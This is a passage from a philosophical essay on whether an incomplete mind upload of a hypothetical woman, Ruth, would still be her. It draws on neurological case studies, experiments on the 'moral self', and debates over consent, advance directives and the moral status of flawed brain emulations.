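One reply is that we can draw a line, just as the law specifies when drivers must turn on their headlights even though daylight fades gradually. Parfit allows this for personal identity, but points out that a line drawn for convenience between two nearly identical cases cannot justify treating one as ordinary survival and the other as death. The law might need to distinguish 494 connections from 495, but that distinction gives Ruth no reason to be relieved.

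McMahan has a better reply. He argues that whether someone still exists depends on whether enough of the same brain can still support consciousness, which is usually clear, while how much reason they have to care about that existence comes in degrees. Death can then be all-or-nothing even though its badness varies. This also lets rules about killing ignore the degrees. *Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence* describes McMahan's view that equal respect for persons overrides differences in the strength of their interest in living.

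The "enough of the same brain" test works well for a patient whose brain is mostly alive. It helps less when devices have replaced much of the brain, because it can then be unclear how much is enough. If Ruth's doctors had replaced half her cortex in a week, they could report precisely which tissue remained and what she remembered, but her executor would still have to ask a court whether she had survived before deciding what to do with her house.

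## What losing a faculty does to a person

Ruth's sister would want to know whether Ruth remembered her, was still kind, and understood that something had happened to her. She would learn little of this from a list of the remaining brain tissue or a score for how many connections had survived. Nobody has made a partial upload, but brain damage has taken each of these abilities from living people, and doctors and relatives have described what remained.

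### Memory for events

In 1981 a motorcycle accident destroyed nearly all of the hippocampus of a Canadian man known as K.C. He lost his episodic memory, the memory of events as he had lived through them. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he could no longer relive or even imagine events in his own life. He lost more than H.M., who still enjoyed telling a few stories about his boyhood. K.C.'s intelligence, language and reasoning were intact, however, and he knew most of the facts about himself and the world that he had learned before the accident. He could also learn new facts, though slowly, according to *Content-specific vulnerability of recent episodic memories in Alzheimer's disease*.

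The accident also changed his personality. K.C. and the people who knew him said he had been an outgoing thrill-seeker. Afterwards he was polite, friendly and reserved, and he rarely started a conversation. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him to rate his own traits, his answers matched his new personality. So K.C. knew what sort of person he was, even though he couldn't remember anything he had done.

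Other patients show the same pattern. D.B., a 79-year-old man whose heart had stopped, could not recall anything he had ever done. *Sameness and the self* reports that he still rated his personality consistently on two occasions, and that his ratings agreed with his daughter's. One explanation is that the brain stores summaries such as "usually stubborn" separately from the events behind them. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* suggests that patients may instead work out what they are like when asked. The difference would matter to an upload, because a stored summary can go out of date.

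After a car hit him while he was cycling in 2002, a 43-year-old engineer known as R.B. lost the sense that his earlier memories were his own. Klein and Nichols (2012) report in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity* that he could recall scenes from his past at will, and that other people confirmed them. But remembering a childhood day at the beach was like "looking at a photo of someone else's vacation". He accepted that he had a degree from MIT, but his vivid memories of studying there seemed to belong to another person.

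R.B. still knew his name, history and character. He could plan for the future, and memories he formed after the accident felt normal. The feeling that his older memories were his own returned one memory at a time, in no order he could discover, and was complete after about eight months.

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held that nobody can remember an event without being convinced that they were there, which would make R.B.'s case impossible. Klein and Nichols conclude that the conviction is a separate component, which the brain normally adds to a memory. Roache, in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, disputes their account of what R.B. experienced. The case rests on one man's descriptions, and he never doubted intellectually that the events had happened to him.

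R.B.'s case also bears on an old objection to defining a person by their memories. If people can remember only their own experiences, then calling something a memory already assumes whose experience it was, so the definition is circular. Parfit avoids this with "quasi-memory", an apparent memory with the right kind of causal link to an experience that somebody had, whether or not it was the person remembering. The philosopher Marya Schechtman replied that an apparent memory with no owner would be either a delusion or a memory whose owner we had assumed without saying so. Klein and Nichols answer that R.B.'s remembered scenes were accurate, so they were not delusions, and that he did not experience them as his own.

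If they are right, an upload of Ruth could recall her whole life correctly but feel as if it were reading someone else's diary. Tests of recall would not reveal this, so someone would have to ask the upload whether the memories felt like its own.

### Moral character

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont. He survived, but people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". They meant that his character had changed, not that he had forgotten them. He had been responsible and was now impulsive and foul-mouthed.

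In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) tested how losing different faculties affects whether people think someone is still the same person. In one of their five experiments, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident. They then rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 if the transplant left his mind unchanged and 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects, a difference small enough to be chance. It rose to 3.7 if he had lost his memories or all his desires, and to 4.8 if he had lost his moral conscience. Since 4 was neutral, 4.8 was only mild disagreement that he was still Jim.

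In another experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one trait, and rated from 0% to 100% how much each would change the person. In a third, 79 people rated changes in a friend they had not seen for forty years.

| Type of trait | Average change if a pill removed it | Average change in an old friend's "true self" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 61% | 62% |
| Personality traits unrelated to morality | 52% | 45% |
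| Basic cognition, such as attention | Not tested | 38% |
| Memories | 39% | 36% |
| Desires and preferences | 40% | 31% |
| Perception | 38% | 30% |

Ratings varied widely even within a category. Participants thought that losing memories of commuting to work would change a person by 22%, and losing cherished memories of time with parents by 53%. Strohminger and Nichols infer that memories matter to identity mainly through their connection to relationships. In the remaining experiments, participants judged which traits would follow a soul into a new body or survive reincarnation. Moral traits again came first, whether or not participants believed in souls.

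The imagined cases don't show how people react when someone they love really changes. *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2015) surveyed 248 people from online support groups, mostly patients' spouses and partners, about someone with a degenerative disease. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy, honesty and social restraint. Another 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly attacks movement.

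Relatives rated whether the patient was still the same person underneath on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The diseases had impaired daily life about equally, so overall disability does not explain the difference. On the combined identity questions, the gap between frontotemporal dementia and ALS was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large, and the gap between the two dementias was less than half of one.

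Strohminger and Nichols then estimated the effect of each symptom on perceived identity change, holding the others constant. Change in moral traits was by far the strongest predictor. A rise of one standard deviation in moral change went with a rise of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. Loss of language had a small effect (a standardised coefficient of 0.15), while memory loss, depression, difficulty with movement and changes in other personality traits had no detectable effect.

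The conclusion that amnesia does not matter is too strong. In the main analysis, relatives rated moral change on fifteen traits but memory loss on only one item, which is a noisier measure, and noise usually makes an effect look smaller. When the researchers analysed the Alzheimer's patients separately and measured memory with five items, its estimated effect was 0.28, compared with about 0.52 for morality. The memory estimate was not statistically significant, but a sample of 114 could easily miss an effect of that size.

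### Different, or a different person?

In *Nothing Personal* (2018), Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue that many such experiments confuse similarity with personal identity. A kind man who becomes cruel has changed a great deal, though he is still the same man. People may call him a different person, but nobody thinks he needs a new passport or that his debts have disappeared.

De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018) reply in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity* that similarity cannot explain the results. Participants are more willing to say that a man is still himself when he goes from cruel to kind than when he goes from kind to cruel, though he changes equally in both cases. De Freitas and colleagues think people regard goodness as a person's essence, so improvement seems to show who someone really is, while corruption seems to make that person disappear. They add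 that a passport tracks legal identity, which can stay with a body after the person seems to be gone.

In their reply, *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, Starmans and Bloom accept the asymmetry but not the conclusion. They say that people may see improvement as a smaller change because they believe the goodness was already there, and that someone who says "I'm just not myself today" does not mean it literally.

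In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues repeated the story about Jim and, to test what participants meant by their answers, also asked how many people it described, apart from the doctors. Participants again agreed least that the patient was "still Jim" when he had no conscience, though the difference from the patient without memories was half the original size and could have been due to chance. But 93% of those who read about the patient without a conscience counted one person, as did 91% for the patient without memories and 86% for the unchanged patient. In a similar experiment about Gage, more than 90% counted one person whether he had become better or worse.

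Lithuanian makes it easier to test which kind of sameness people mean, because it has separate expressions for being the same individual (*tas pats*) and being of the same kind (*toks pats*). INCET's *New paper co-authored by Vilius Dranseika* summarises such a study, which Dranseika ran with Nichols and Strohminger. When participants called a morally altered person dramatically different, they meant that the person had different qualities but was still the same individual.

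Judgements about duty are the best evidence that people think losing a faculty can make someone a different person, not just a changed one. In *The moral self and moral duties*, Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) asked 290 people to imagine a mad scientist swapping the brains of a stranger and someone close to them. When the swap changed nothing else, 18% said that neither patient was really their loved one. This rose to 32% if both patients had lost their memories and 40% if they had lost their consciences. Participants who read about lost consciences were also more likely to say that they would save neither patient from death. Everett and colleagues argue that if someone merely becomes less similar to their former self, this should not weaken a duty to them.

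However, these participants also learned that the patients showed no reaction to threats to torture people they had once loved. A participant might refuse to save such a patient because he seemed cold or dangerous, while still believing he was the same man. So the experiment may have measured how much people valued the relationship.

Relationships seem to drive many of these judgements. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that people expected a change to alter someone's identity more if they expected it to affect that person's relationships. Among the relatives of real patients, perceived identity change accounted statistically for the whole link between moral decline and a worsening relationship. Strohminger and Nichols think the loss of identity damaged the relationship, and their statistical model fitted less well when they reversed the order. But the relatives answered everything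 in one survey, which is weak evidence about whether the identity change or the damage to the relationship came first. A husband whose wife has become cold and dishonest may say she seems like a stranger because the marriage has become painful.

The pattern of answers itself is fairly well established. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, successfully replicated the 2014 work. Lee and Feldman also replicated earlier experiments in which people saw moral improvement as closer to someone's true self, according to *Value Judgments and the True Self*, a record in FORRT's database of replications. The effect in one of those experiments was about half its original size.

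*Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* offers a way to understand such answers. Some words have both a descriptive meaning and one that concerns values. A man who fakes his data may be a scientist by profession, yet his colleagues may say he is no scientist at all. Likewise, people who say that the man after the accident is not Gage may mean that he no longer embodies what mattered about Gage. If Ruth came out of surgery willing to cheat her pupils, her sister might say, correctly in this sense, that Ruth was gone, without thinking that Ruth had died.

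### Emotion

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had surgery to remove a tumour and some damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. Elliot's intelligence, memory and language tested as normal or better. But he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort a set of documents, and he lost his job, his savings and his marriage. He told the story calmly, as if it had happened to somebody else. He also noticed that subjects that had once moved him no longer made him feel anything.

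Elliot could list the likely results of a choice and describe what a decent person would do, but he did not feel that some results mattered more than others. So removing emotion leaves a person's other abilities nearly intact but makes the person worse at using them.

It is harder to say whether losing emotion would also take away someone's moral character. In the 2014 experiment, the patient without a conscience could neither judge right from wrong nor feel moved by suffering, so participants reacted to both losses together. Among the real patients with frontotemporal dementia, blunted emotion correlated so closely with moral symptoms that Strohminger and Nichols had to leave it out of their model. They could include it for Alzheimer's disease, but detected no separate effect. Relatives may mind a patient's loss of feeling mainly when the patient also becomes unkind.

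### Perception and language

Almost everyone thinks that people who go blind or deaf remain themselves, and the experimental results are consistent with this. But participants in the pill experiment thought that losing the ability to recognise loved ones would change a person by 69%, more than losing empathy (64%), while losing the ability to recognise celebrities would change them by only 19%. Recognising loved ones and recognising celebrities are the same skill, so its importance depends on what the person used it for.

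Even a purely sensory loss can affect much of a person's life. Oliver Sacks wrote about a painter, Mr. I., who lost all colour vision after a car accident at the age of 65. He still knew the names of colours and what colour things should be, but he could no longer see or even imagine colours. Food looked grey and disgusted him, and he could hardly bear to look at his own paintings. His memory, intelligence and character were intact, but he had lost an ability on which his work and many of his pleasures depended.

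Language is different because other people rely on it to find out who someone is. This may explain why relatives in the 2015 study saw some loss of identity in patients who had lost language, even after the researchers accounted for moral change. A silent patient may seem to have disappeared when they have lost only the means of showing who they are. Jacques Lordat, a French professor of medicine, lost his speech after an illness in 1825 and later recovered. He reported that he had gone on thinking about his lectures while he could neither speak nor read. He wrote his account years afterwards and may have remembered his thinking as clearer than it was. But if thought can survive the loss of language, friends could easily judge that an upload with a faulty language system had little of Ruth in it when most of her was there.

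### Not knowing that anything is missing

Mr. I. and Elliot both knew that they had lost something, but many patients with brain damage are unaware of their own deficit, a condition called anosognosia. After a stroke in the right hemisphere, a patient with a paralysed left arm may insist that it works. When a doctor asks them to raise it, they may say that they have just done so, or that they are tired. People who deny that they are blind after brain damage have the same condition.

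Some stroke patients deny that they are paralysed, and they are not usually lying or refusing to face bad news. This denial is much more common after damage to the right hemisphere than to the left, and a wish to avoid bad news should not depend on the side of the stroke. According to one theory, the brain normally compares the movement it intended with the movement that took place. If damage stops this comparison, the patient intends to move and does not notice that the movement failed.

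Memory loss can also leave a person with an outdated view of themselves. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, could still describe her personality, but only as it had been before the illness. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* attributes this to damage to her general knowledge, which kept her from learning anything new about herself. K.C., whose general knowledge had survived, could revise his view of himself.

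An incomplete upload could have either problem. Suppose the engineers ask Ruth's copy whether its memory is good. The copy may rely on a summary Ruth formed long before the scan, "I never forget a pupil's name", and say yes. If its connections are fixed, it will give the same answer even after its memory has failed a hundred times. An upload might also lack the process that would detect the fault, as a patient with paralysis may lack the comparison that would reveal it.

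A little arithmetic shows how weak such a report would be. Suppose the engineers think there is an even chance that a faculty is missing, and that an intact upload would report no problem 95% of the time. If an upload with the missing faculty would also report no problem 80% of the time, then after a reassuring report the chance that the faculty is intact is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

So the report barely changes the chance that the upload is undamaged. If uploads usually noticed the loss, and only 10% of damaged ones reported no problem, the same report would raise that chance to about 90%. These figures are invented, but with any figures, the report's value depends on how often a damaged upload would report a problem, and nobody can measure that without another way of detecting the damage.

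Other people could detect the loss of most faculties. Unlike Chalmers's Joe, whose experience fades while his abilities stay the same, an upload that had lost a function would fail at something. Testers could give it tasks, compare its performance with Ruth's records and ask her family what had changed. Strohminger and Nichols questioned relatives partly because patients with dementia are often unaware of their illness and may not remember their old selves well enough to compare.

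A person's complaint that something is missing deserves more attention than their assurance that nothing is, even when the tests look normal. R.B.'s recall was accurate, so a team that tested uploads only for accurate memories would have judged him healthy.

### What it is like to have lost something

R.B. had to learn to walk again after his accident, and he was surprised that this did not make him sad. He knew that he had once walked, but it did not seem to him that he was the one who had. He said "there was no sense of loss", only of learning a new skill.

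A person can know they have lost a faculty without missing it. To miss it, they apparently have to remember having it, think of that earlier life as their own, and care about the difference. R.B. did not think of his earlier life as his own. K.R. could not compare her present self with her past one. Elliot remembered his feelings and knew he had lost them, but he had too little feeling left to mind very much.

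In 1943 a bullet damaged the left side of Lev Zasetsky's brain and left him with gaps in his vision, his memory and his command of words. Zasetsky, a patient of the Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria, could write but could hardly read what he had written. He spent about twenty-five years filling some 3,000 pages with an account of his injury and his attempts to recover what he had known. His plans and sense of duty seem to have survived very well, as does his capacity to grieve over what he had lost. It is natural to describe him as a whole person trying to get his faculties back.

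People can also stop wanting a lost faculty back. Mr. I. was desperate in the first months, but he gradually came to prefer the night and to find his black and white world beautiful in its own way. About three years after the accident, someone suggested he might regain colour by retraining another part of his brain. He said he would once have welcomed the idea, but now found it repugnant.

His change of mind does not show that the loss was small. He formed his earlier preferences while he still remembered what colour was like and his later ones after the loss had changed him, so he never judged from both perspectives at once. But he had reasons for his answer, because he had learned new ways of looking, working and enjoying himself. R.B.'s calm, by contrast, came from a broken connection to his past, and it ended as the connection returned.

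### A collection of faculties, or someone who has them?

Talk of losing a faculty suggests an owner who remains after the loss. Reid thought there was one: "I am something that thinks, and acts, and suffers." David Hume looked inside himself for such an owner and reported finding only particular perceptions, so he described the self as a bundle of them. A related modern view treats a person as a bundle of faculties. On this view, each loss leaves a smaller bundle, and there is no separate owner who undergoes the losses.

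R.B.'s case is awkward for Reid's view. If a single subject simply possessed all its memories, it is hard to see why the sense of owning them would return one at a time and in random order. A follower of Reid can answer that R.B. always owned the memories and lost only the feeling of ownership, much as someone may forget that a coat is theirs. This answer is consistent, but it means that feeling like a single subject is no longer evidence of being one, and Reid relied heavily on that evidence.

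Zasetsky's case is awkward for the bundle theory of the self. His grief was about his damaged vision and memory, and it organised his whole life around those losses, so it was not just one more item beside them. A defender of the theory can reply that the items in the bundle are connected, and that some represent and evaluate others. But then the word "bundle" is misleading, because the connections matter as much as the parts. Elliot is an example, because his remaining abilities were excellent, but the person he had been depended on emotion to use them.

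Register argues in *Does cognitive psychology imply pluralism about the self?* that how we conceive of ourselves partly determines what a self is. If so, a change in how someone thinks of their past could change their self as well as their opinion of that past. This view has some appeal in R.B.'s case, but it fits K.R. poorly, because she still thought she had her old personality after she had lost it.

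Reid's view of the self and the bundle view can both accept that a person survives losing some faculties, but they disagree about what would happen if every faculty disappeared. A follower of Reid could say that the subject still existed with nothing left to do, while on the bundle view nothing would remain. Imagining uploads lets us consider separately the losses that injuries usually cause together.

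### Three imagined uploads

Suppose that engineers produce three copies of Ruth from the same scan, and that each lacks one thing.

The copy whose connections cannot change would form no new memories. Unlike K.C., it would have all of Ruth's old memories, and unlike R.B., it would feel that they were its own. It would recognise her sister, love her and tell stories about the school. If someone explained its condition, it could understand and be upset, because it would remember having a good memory and care about losing it. Twenty minutes later it would be cheerful again and deny that anything was wrong.

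Mr. I. took years to come to terms with his loss, but the copy could never begin to, because adapting is a kind of learning. Every explanation would be the first it had heard. Its sister might stop explaining, and its contentment would then depend on her silence. It would still be reasonable to call the copy a damaged Ruth, because there is someone who can miss what is gone, even if only for a few minutes at a time.

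The copy without emotion remembers everything and goes on learning. It knows that the boy who cried on Ruth's first day needed comfort, and it can explain why a teacher should have comforted him. Like Elliot, it would probably notice the change and could describe it accurately, but it could not feel sad about it. If the engineers asked whether it wanted its feelings back, it might have no preference. They could not judge from this indifference how much Ruth had lost, because the loss had removed the ability to care about it.

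Whether this copy is still kind depends on what kindness is. It might keep Ruth's promises and treat pupils fairly because it knows she thought this was right. Her sister would probably find it correct but cold, and could say Ruth was gone in the same sense that Gage's friends said he was. But if the copy still has experiences, such as seeing and thinking, then someone is living without feelings.

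The copy of Ruth without consciousness remembers, learns, laughs at the right moments and comforts her sister when their brother dies, but it has no experiences. A functionalist would conclude that the engineers matched Ruth's behaviour without copying her organisation exactly, while a biological theorist would expect any digital copy to lack consciousness.

Consciousness differs from the other faculties. The copy without it can do everything Ruth could, unlike the other two copies, and it cannot miss anything because there is no one to feel the absence. A bundle theorist who counted only abilities would have to call it the most complete of the three. They could avoid this by treating consciousness as something the other faculties need before they count as parts of a self. Someone who agrees with Reid would say more directly that the subject is missing, and that Ruth's abilities remain but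 nobody has them.

This copy's report that nothing is missing would be no better evidence than a patient's report in Schneider's chip test, and asking the family would not help either. If Ruth's sister filled in the questionnaire from the 2015 study, she would probably rate the copy without consciousness as most like Ruth, then the copy that forgets, and then the copy without emotion. But the copy without consciousness would have to rank last on whether it offered Ruth any further life of her own.

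## Consent, moral status and the choice to become an incomplete upload

A person would have to agree to a scan before anyone knew which faculties their copy would lack. They also could not be sure that the copy would be conscious, or that it would be the same person. How much these doubts should worry the person depends on what they would give up, and a scan good enough to copy them would destroy their brain.

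| Result | Ruth has a month to live | Ruth is healthy, with thirty years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The upload is not conscious | She loses a month | She loses thirty years |
| It is conscious but somebody else | She loses a month, and a new person starts life with her memories | She loses thirty years, and a new person starts life with her memories |
| It is Ruth, with a small loss | She gains years of life | She swaps one life for another |
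| It is Ruth, with a severe loss | She gains years of diminished life | She has damaged a healthy mind |
| It is Ruth, suffering and unable to say so | Worse than dying | Worse than dying |
| She refuses the scan | A month, then death | Thirty years |

A rough calculation shows how the doubts combine. Let p be the chance that the upload is conscious, q the chance that a conscious upload would be Ruth, k the value of a year of its life compared with an ordinary year, and T the number of years it would run. The scan is then worth

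p × q × k × T

ordinary years to her. If p is 0.8, q is 0.5, k is 0.6 and T is 20, that comes to 4.8 years. This is far more than a month and far less than thirty years. A healthy Ruth would need the upload to run for 125 years just to break even.

These figures are invented, and they leave out suffering. Suppose there is a chance b that, if Ruth survives, her life will be as bad as an ordinary life is good. Each year is then worth 0.6(1 − b) − b on average, which is negative if b is above 37.5%. Ruth should then refuse even if she is dying, unless she could rely on someone to switch the upload off. Waiting until she had died naturally would avoid the loss of a month but not this risk.

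### Agar's wager

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks uploading would be irrational for almost anyone offered it. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar, 2011), he calls his argument Searle's Wager, after John Searle's view that computers cannot think. If Searle is right, people who upload kill themselves and leave an unconscious machine behind. If the futurist Ray Kurzweil is right, they live on with vastly greater intelligence. People who refuse stay alive in either case, with whatever improvements a living brain allows.

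Agar says that uploading could be irrational even for someone who is 80% sure of Kurzweil's view. The probabilities alone don't show this, because an 80% chance of a life more than 1.25 times as good as the present one is a good bet on average. Agar therefore also argues that medicine will probably learn to extend biological life greatly before anyone can upload, so people who upload will be risking a lot. He adds that the extra benefits of uploading will matter less to them than their size suggests. Similarly, most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average.

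Neil Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* that a rule against doing anything that might cause death cannot guide action, because too many actions carry some risk. John Danaher's blog post *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) describes Agar's response. Agar accepted that the risk has to be reasonably large, and argued that it is, because well-informed people disagree about whether computers can think. He imagined an all-knowing being who offers you a small cash prize if your philosophical views are true and death if they are false. Agar is confident of his own views but would not take the bet. Danaher objects that this repeats the original wager without giving a new reason to accept it.

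Levy also argued that people already living long, enhanced lives might value the further gains from uploading much more than we do, just as a multimillionaire might find $1 million hardly worth having. In an IEET article on the debate, Danaher adds that Agar judges the benefits as people today would, but the risks as their enhanced descendants would.

These are good replies when the upload improves on the original. An incomplete upload takes something away, so for a healthy person Agar's conclusion is much better supported. Agar allows that it does not cover the dying, who may have little or nothing to lose. But none of his four outcomes is worse than death, and a LessWrong discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* raises the possibility that a sadist could copy an upload and torture the copies.

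Agar is more relaxed about hybrid brains. He expects people to accept devices for peripheral tasks such as processing vision, but to refuse them for the thinking they consider essential to their conscious experience. But if Lamme is right about visual experience, a person could lose part of their conscious life even with a device for vision.

Mandik (2015), in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, finds the arguments for and against survival equally compelling and looks for a way around them. He argues that believing one survives uploading has a kind of evolutionary advantage, because believers will leave digital successors that could outlast a disaster fatal to all biological life. He treats whether this is a rational basis for the belief as a separate question. The advantage would be little help to Ruth, who wants to know whether she will wake up, because successors who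 believed they had woken up would exist whether or not she did.

### Who can consent?

When Ruth consents to ordinary surgery, she will live with the result herself. If her upload would be somebody else, she can consent to losing her own brain, but nobody can ask the new person whether they want to start life with a damaged memory. On the figures above, the chance of creating such a person is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, the same as the chance that Ruth survives.

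Ruth would also need to know what she was agreeing to. Linssen and Koene point out that more accurate tracing takes more computing time, and that each increase in time brings a smaller improvement. They expect people to make different trade-offs between cost and accuracy, and companies to sell versions at different prices. But until someone has made an upload, no company can tell Ruth which memories she would probably lose with a cheaper version.

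If Ruth were already too ill to decide, her sister might have to decide for her. *Dresser*, a University of Virginia School of Law report on a lecture by the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, states that most scholars and officials think families should make treatment decisions for relatives who cannot, within limits that guard against both overtreatment and undertreatment. Uploading would strain this arrangement, because a sister who could not bear to lose Ruth might approve a copy that comforted her but was itself miserable.

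Ruth could avoid leaving the decision to her sister by writing instructions in advance, as some people do in case they develop dementia. Philosophers have argued for decades about how much authority such instructions should have.

### Earlier wishes and present interests

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for following the wishes people expressed before they developed dementia. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, distinguishes between considering a person with dementia as they are now and considering them in light of their whole life, of which dementia is only the last stage. He later discussed Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease who painted much the same picture every day and seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin supposed that, while still competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness. He thought that if she became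 seriously ill, her doctors should obey it and let her die.

Dworkin gave two reasons. The first is respect for Margo's autonomy, which includes the right to decide in advance how her life should go. The second is concern for her welfare. Margo has experiential interests, such as enjoying her painting, but she also had critical interests, which come from her convictions about what makes a life good. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, Dworkin thought it would be cruel to make her live through a period that conflicted with those convictions, even if she had forgotten them.

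Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replies that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy life. Healthy people who sign directives may be badly wrong about what dementia will be like for them, and doctors have obligations to the patient in front of them. Mr. I., a painter who lost his colour vision, is an example of how far a person's preferences can change after a loss.

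Others argue that the patient's present views carry some authority. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, argues that many people with dementia can still value things, not merely want them, and so still have critical interests. *Advance decisions in dementia* defends a more modest right of patients to make their own choices now, because doing so gives them a sense of liberty.

### Which wishes would bind a copy?

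Dworkin's argument depends on Margo being the same person who signed the document. He believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia, and said he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if it did not. This was a fairly safe assumption, because Margo still had the same living body and brain. A stand-alone copy of Ruth has neither, so her instructions might have no more authority over it than a stranger's.

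Suppose Ruth left instructions that her savings should go to the school library, and that nobody should run a copy of her that did not care about children. The scan damages some of the brain tissue her moral character depended on. The copy remembers every pupil and reasons well, but no longer cares what happens to any of them. It wants to keep the money and go on running.

Unlike Margo, this copy can object to the earlier directive. If it is Ruth, she has changed her mind, and competent adults are normally free to revoke their instructions. If it is somebody else, Ruth had no right to decide whether that person should live. Either way, the copy has a strong case for being allowed to continue, although its claim to the savings is much weaker if it is not Ruth. The dispute between Dworkin and Dresser applies only if the copy is Ruth and can no longer make decisions. If it is somebody else and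 cannot make decisions, its present interests should come first.

Ruth's second instruction has another problem. Before anyone runs the copy, there is nobody whose present interests could outweigh her wishes, and the engineers can leave it off. But they may have to run it to find out whether it cares about children, and the running copy may be someone who wants to live.

The copy that cannot form memories still has Ruth's values and can reason, but it can't remember what it decided an hour ago. Its carers could ask it the same question in fifty separate conversations and compare the answers. Consistent answers would show a stable preference, but the copy can never get used to its condition, so they would not show what it would think if it did.

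### Moral status when capacities are missing

A being has moral status if how others treat it matters for that being's own sake. Linssen and Koene note that there is no agreement about which capacity gives a being this status. The suggestions they list include consciousness, self-awareness, the ability to act on one's own motives, and an understanding of oneself as someone whose experiences continue over time. A healthy adult has all of these, so it rarely matters which one counts, but an incomplete upload could have some without the others.

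| What moral status depends on | An upload that feels pain but cannot reason | An upload that reasons but has no experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling pleasure and pain | It matters | It does not matter |
| Reasoning and acting on reasons | It has little or no status of its own | It matters, if reasoning without consciousness counts |
| Awareness of oneself over time | It depends whether it has any sense of its own future | It can describe its future but is not aware of it |
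| Relationships with others | It matters to anyone who cares for it | It matters to people who live with it as Ruth |

Each of these accounts has a consequence that is hard to accept. If only reasoning counts, people would be free to ignore the pain of the upload in the first column, and of human infants. If only pleasure and pain count, nobody would owe anything to a copy of Ruth that was conscious and had plans but felt neither. Chalmers calls such beings Vulcans, after the characters in *Star Trek*, and thinks it would be wrong to kill one for convenience. If only relationships count, an upload would lose its moral status when the last person who cared about it died.

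In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza avoid choosing between these accounts. They argue that if one being deserves moral consideration and another does not, there must be a relevant difference between them, and that only psychological and social differences are directly relevant. A copy of Ruth that cannot form memories does differ psychologically from Ruth. But H.M. had a similar loss, and nobody thinks his amnesia made it acceptable to mistreat him. If the copy is conscious, it is hard to see why the same loss should count against it.

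This comparison works only for losses that people also suffer. We know of no patient who reasons as well as Ruth but experiences nothing, so the comparison can't guide us on the copy without consciousness.

### Flawed emulations that might suffer

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat virtual animals. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, Sandberg advises researchers to treat an emulation as though it might have every mental capacity of the brain it copies. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, researchers should assume that pinching an emulated mouse's tail is cruel too. They could give the emulation virtual painkillers or leave out its pain system.

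In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged human emulations that we would have a duty to look after. Researchers might not be allowed to switch them off, and it is unclear whether they could store the emulations while trying to make a better version. In a talk described in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he said that an emulation might have rights but a life not worth living, or be unable to express its wishes.

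The philosopher Thomas Metzinger takes a stricter position. Gizmodo quotes him comparing the creation of the first conscious machines to genetically engineering infants with mental disabilities for research. He expects such machines to have many deficits, to experience them, and to have no representative on an ethics committee. An incomplete emulation fits his description closely. Unlike those machines, Ruth asked for the scan, but her request is relevant only if the copy is Ruth.

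Sandberg's principle is a sensible default, but it gives less guidance when the emulation is incomplete. A damaged copy might suffer in ways the original never did. Linssen and Koene suggest that cheap emulations could make people more prone to mental disorders, or even create disorders that do not occur in nature. If the copy's pain system were stuck on and its speech had failed, treating it like a healthy Ruth would do it serious harm. Its carers would need to look for signs of distress in its brain activity, which they could record in full.

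Sandberg also thinks that some harms would be smaller for an emulation. It could die and be restored from a backup, losing only the memories formed since that backup was made. A copy whose connections never change would form no such memories, so it would lose little more than its train of thought if it were restarted from the original file. Deleting every copy of the file would still end its life.

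More recent work has moved towards measuring and preventing digital suffering. *The Mousing Problem* (preprint, March 2026) argues that Eon's simulated fly makes such suffering an empirical question, citing existing experiments on genetically altered mice as support. This claim goes too far, because the fly has no changing internal state and is therefore a poor subject for research on suffering. Measurements of an emulated mouse could show whether the circuits involved in pain were active, but not whether activity in a computer is felt as pain.

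*Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, from Meditations on Digital Minds, argues that restrictions can be useful without being complete, just as a vaccine can do a lot of good without stopping every infection. Temporary or local bans on particular kinds of digital mind could greatly reduce the number that people create and mistreat. For uploads, such bans could reasonably start with emulations that cannot report their own condition.

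### Whether other people accept the upload

Even if Ruth's copy is conscious and has moral status, her family and the courts still have to decide whether to treat it as Ruth. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, argue that these decisions partly determine who the copy is, because personal identity is largely a social construct.

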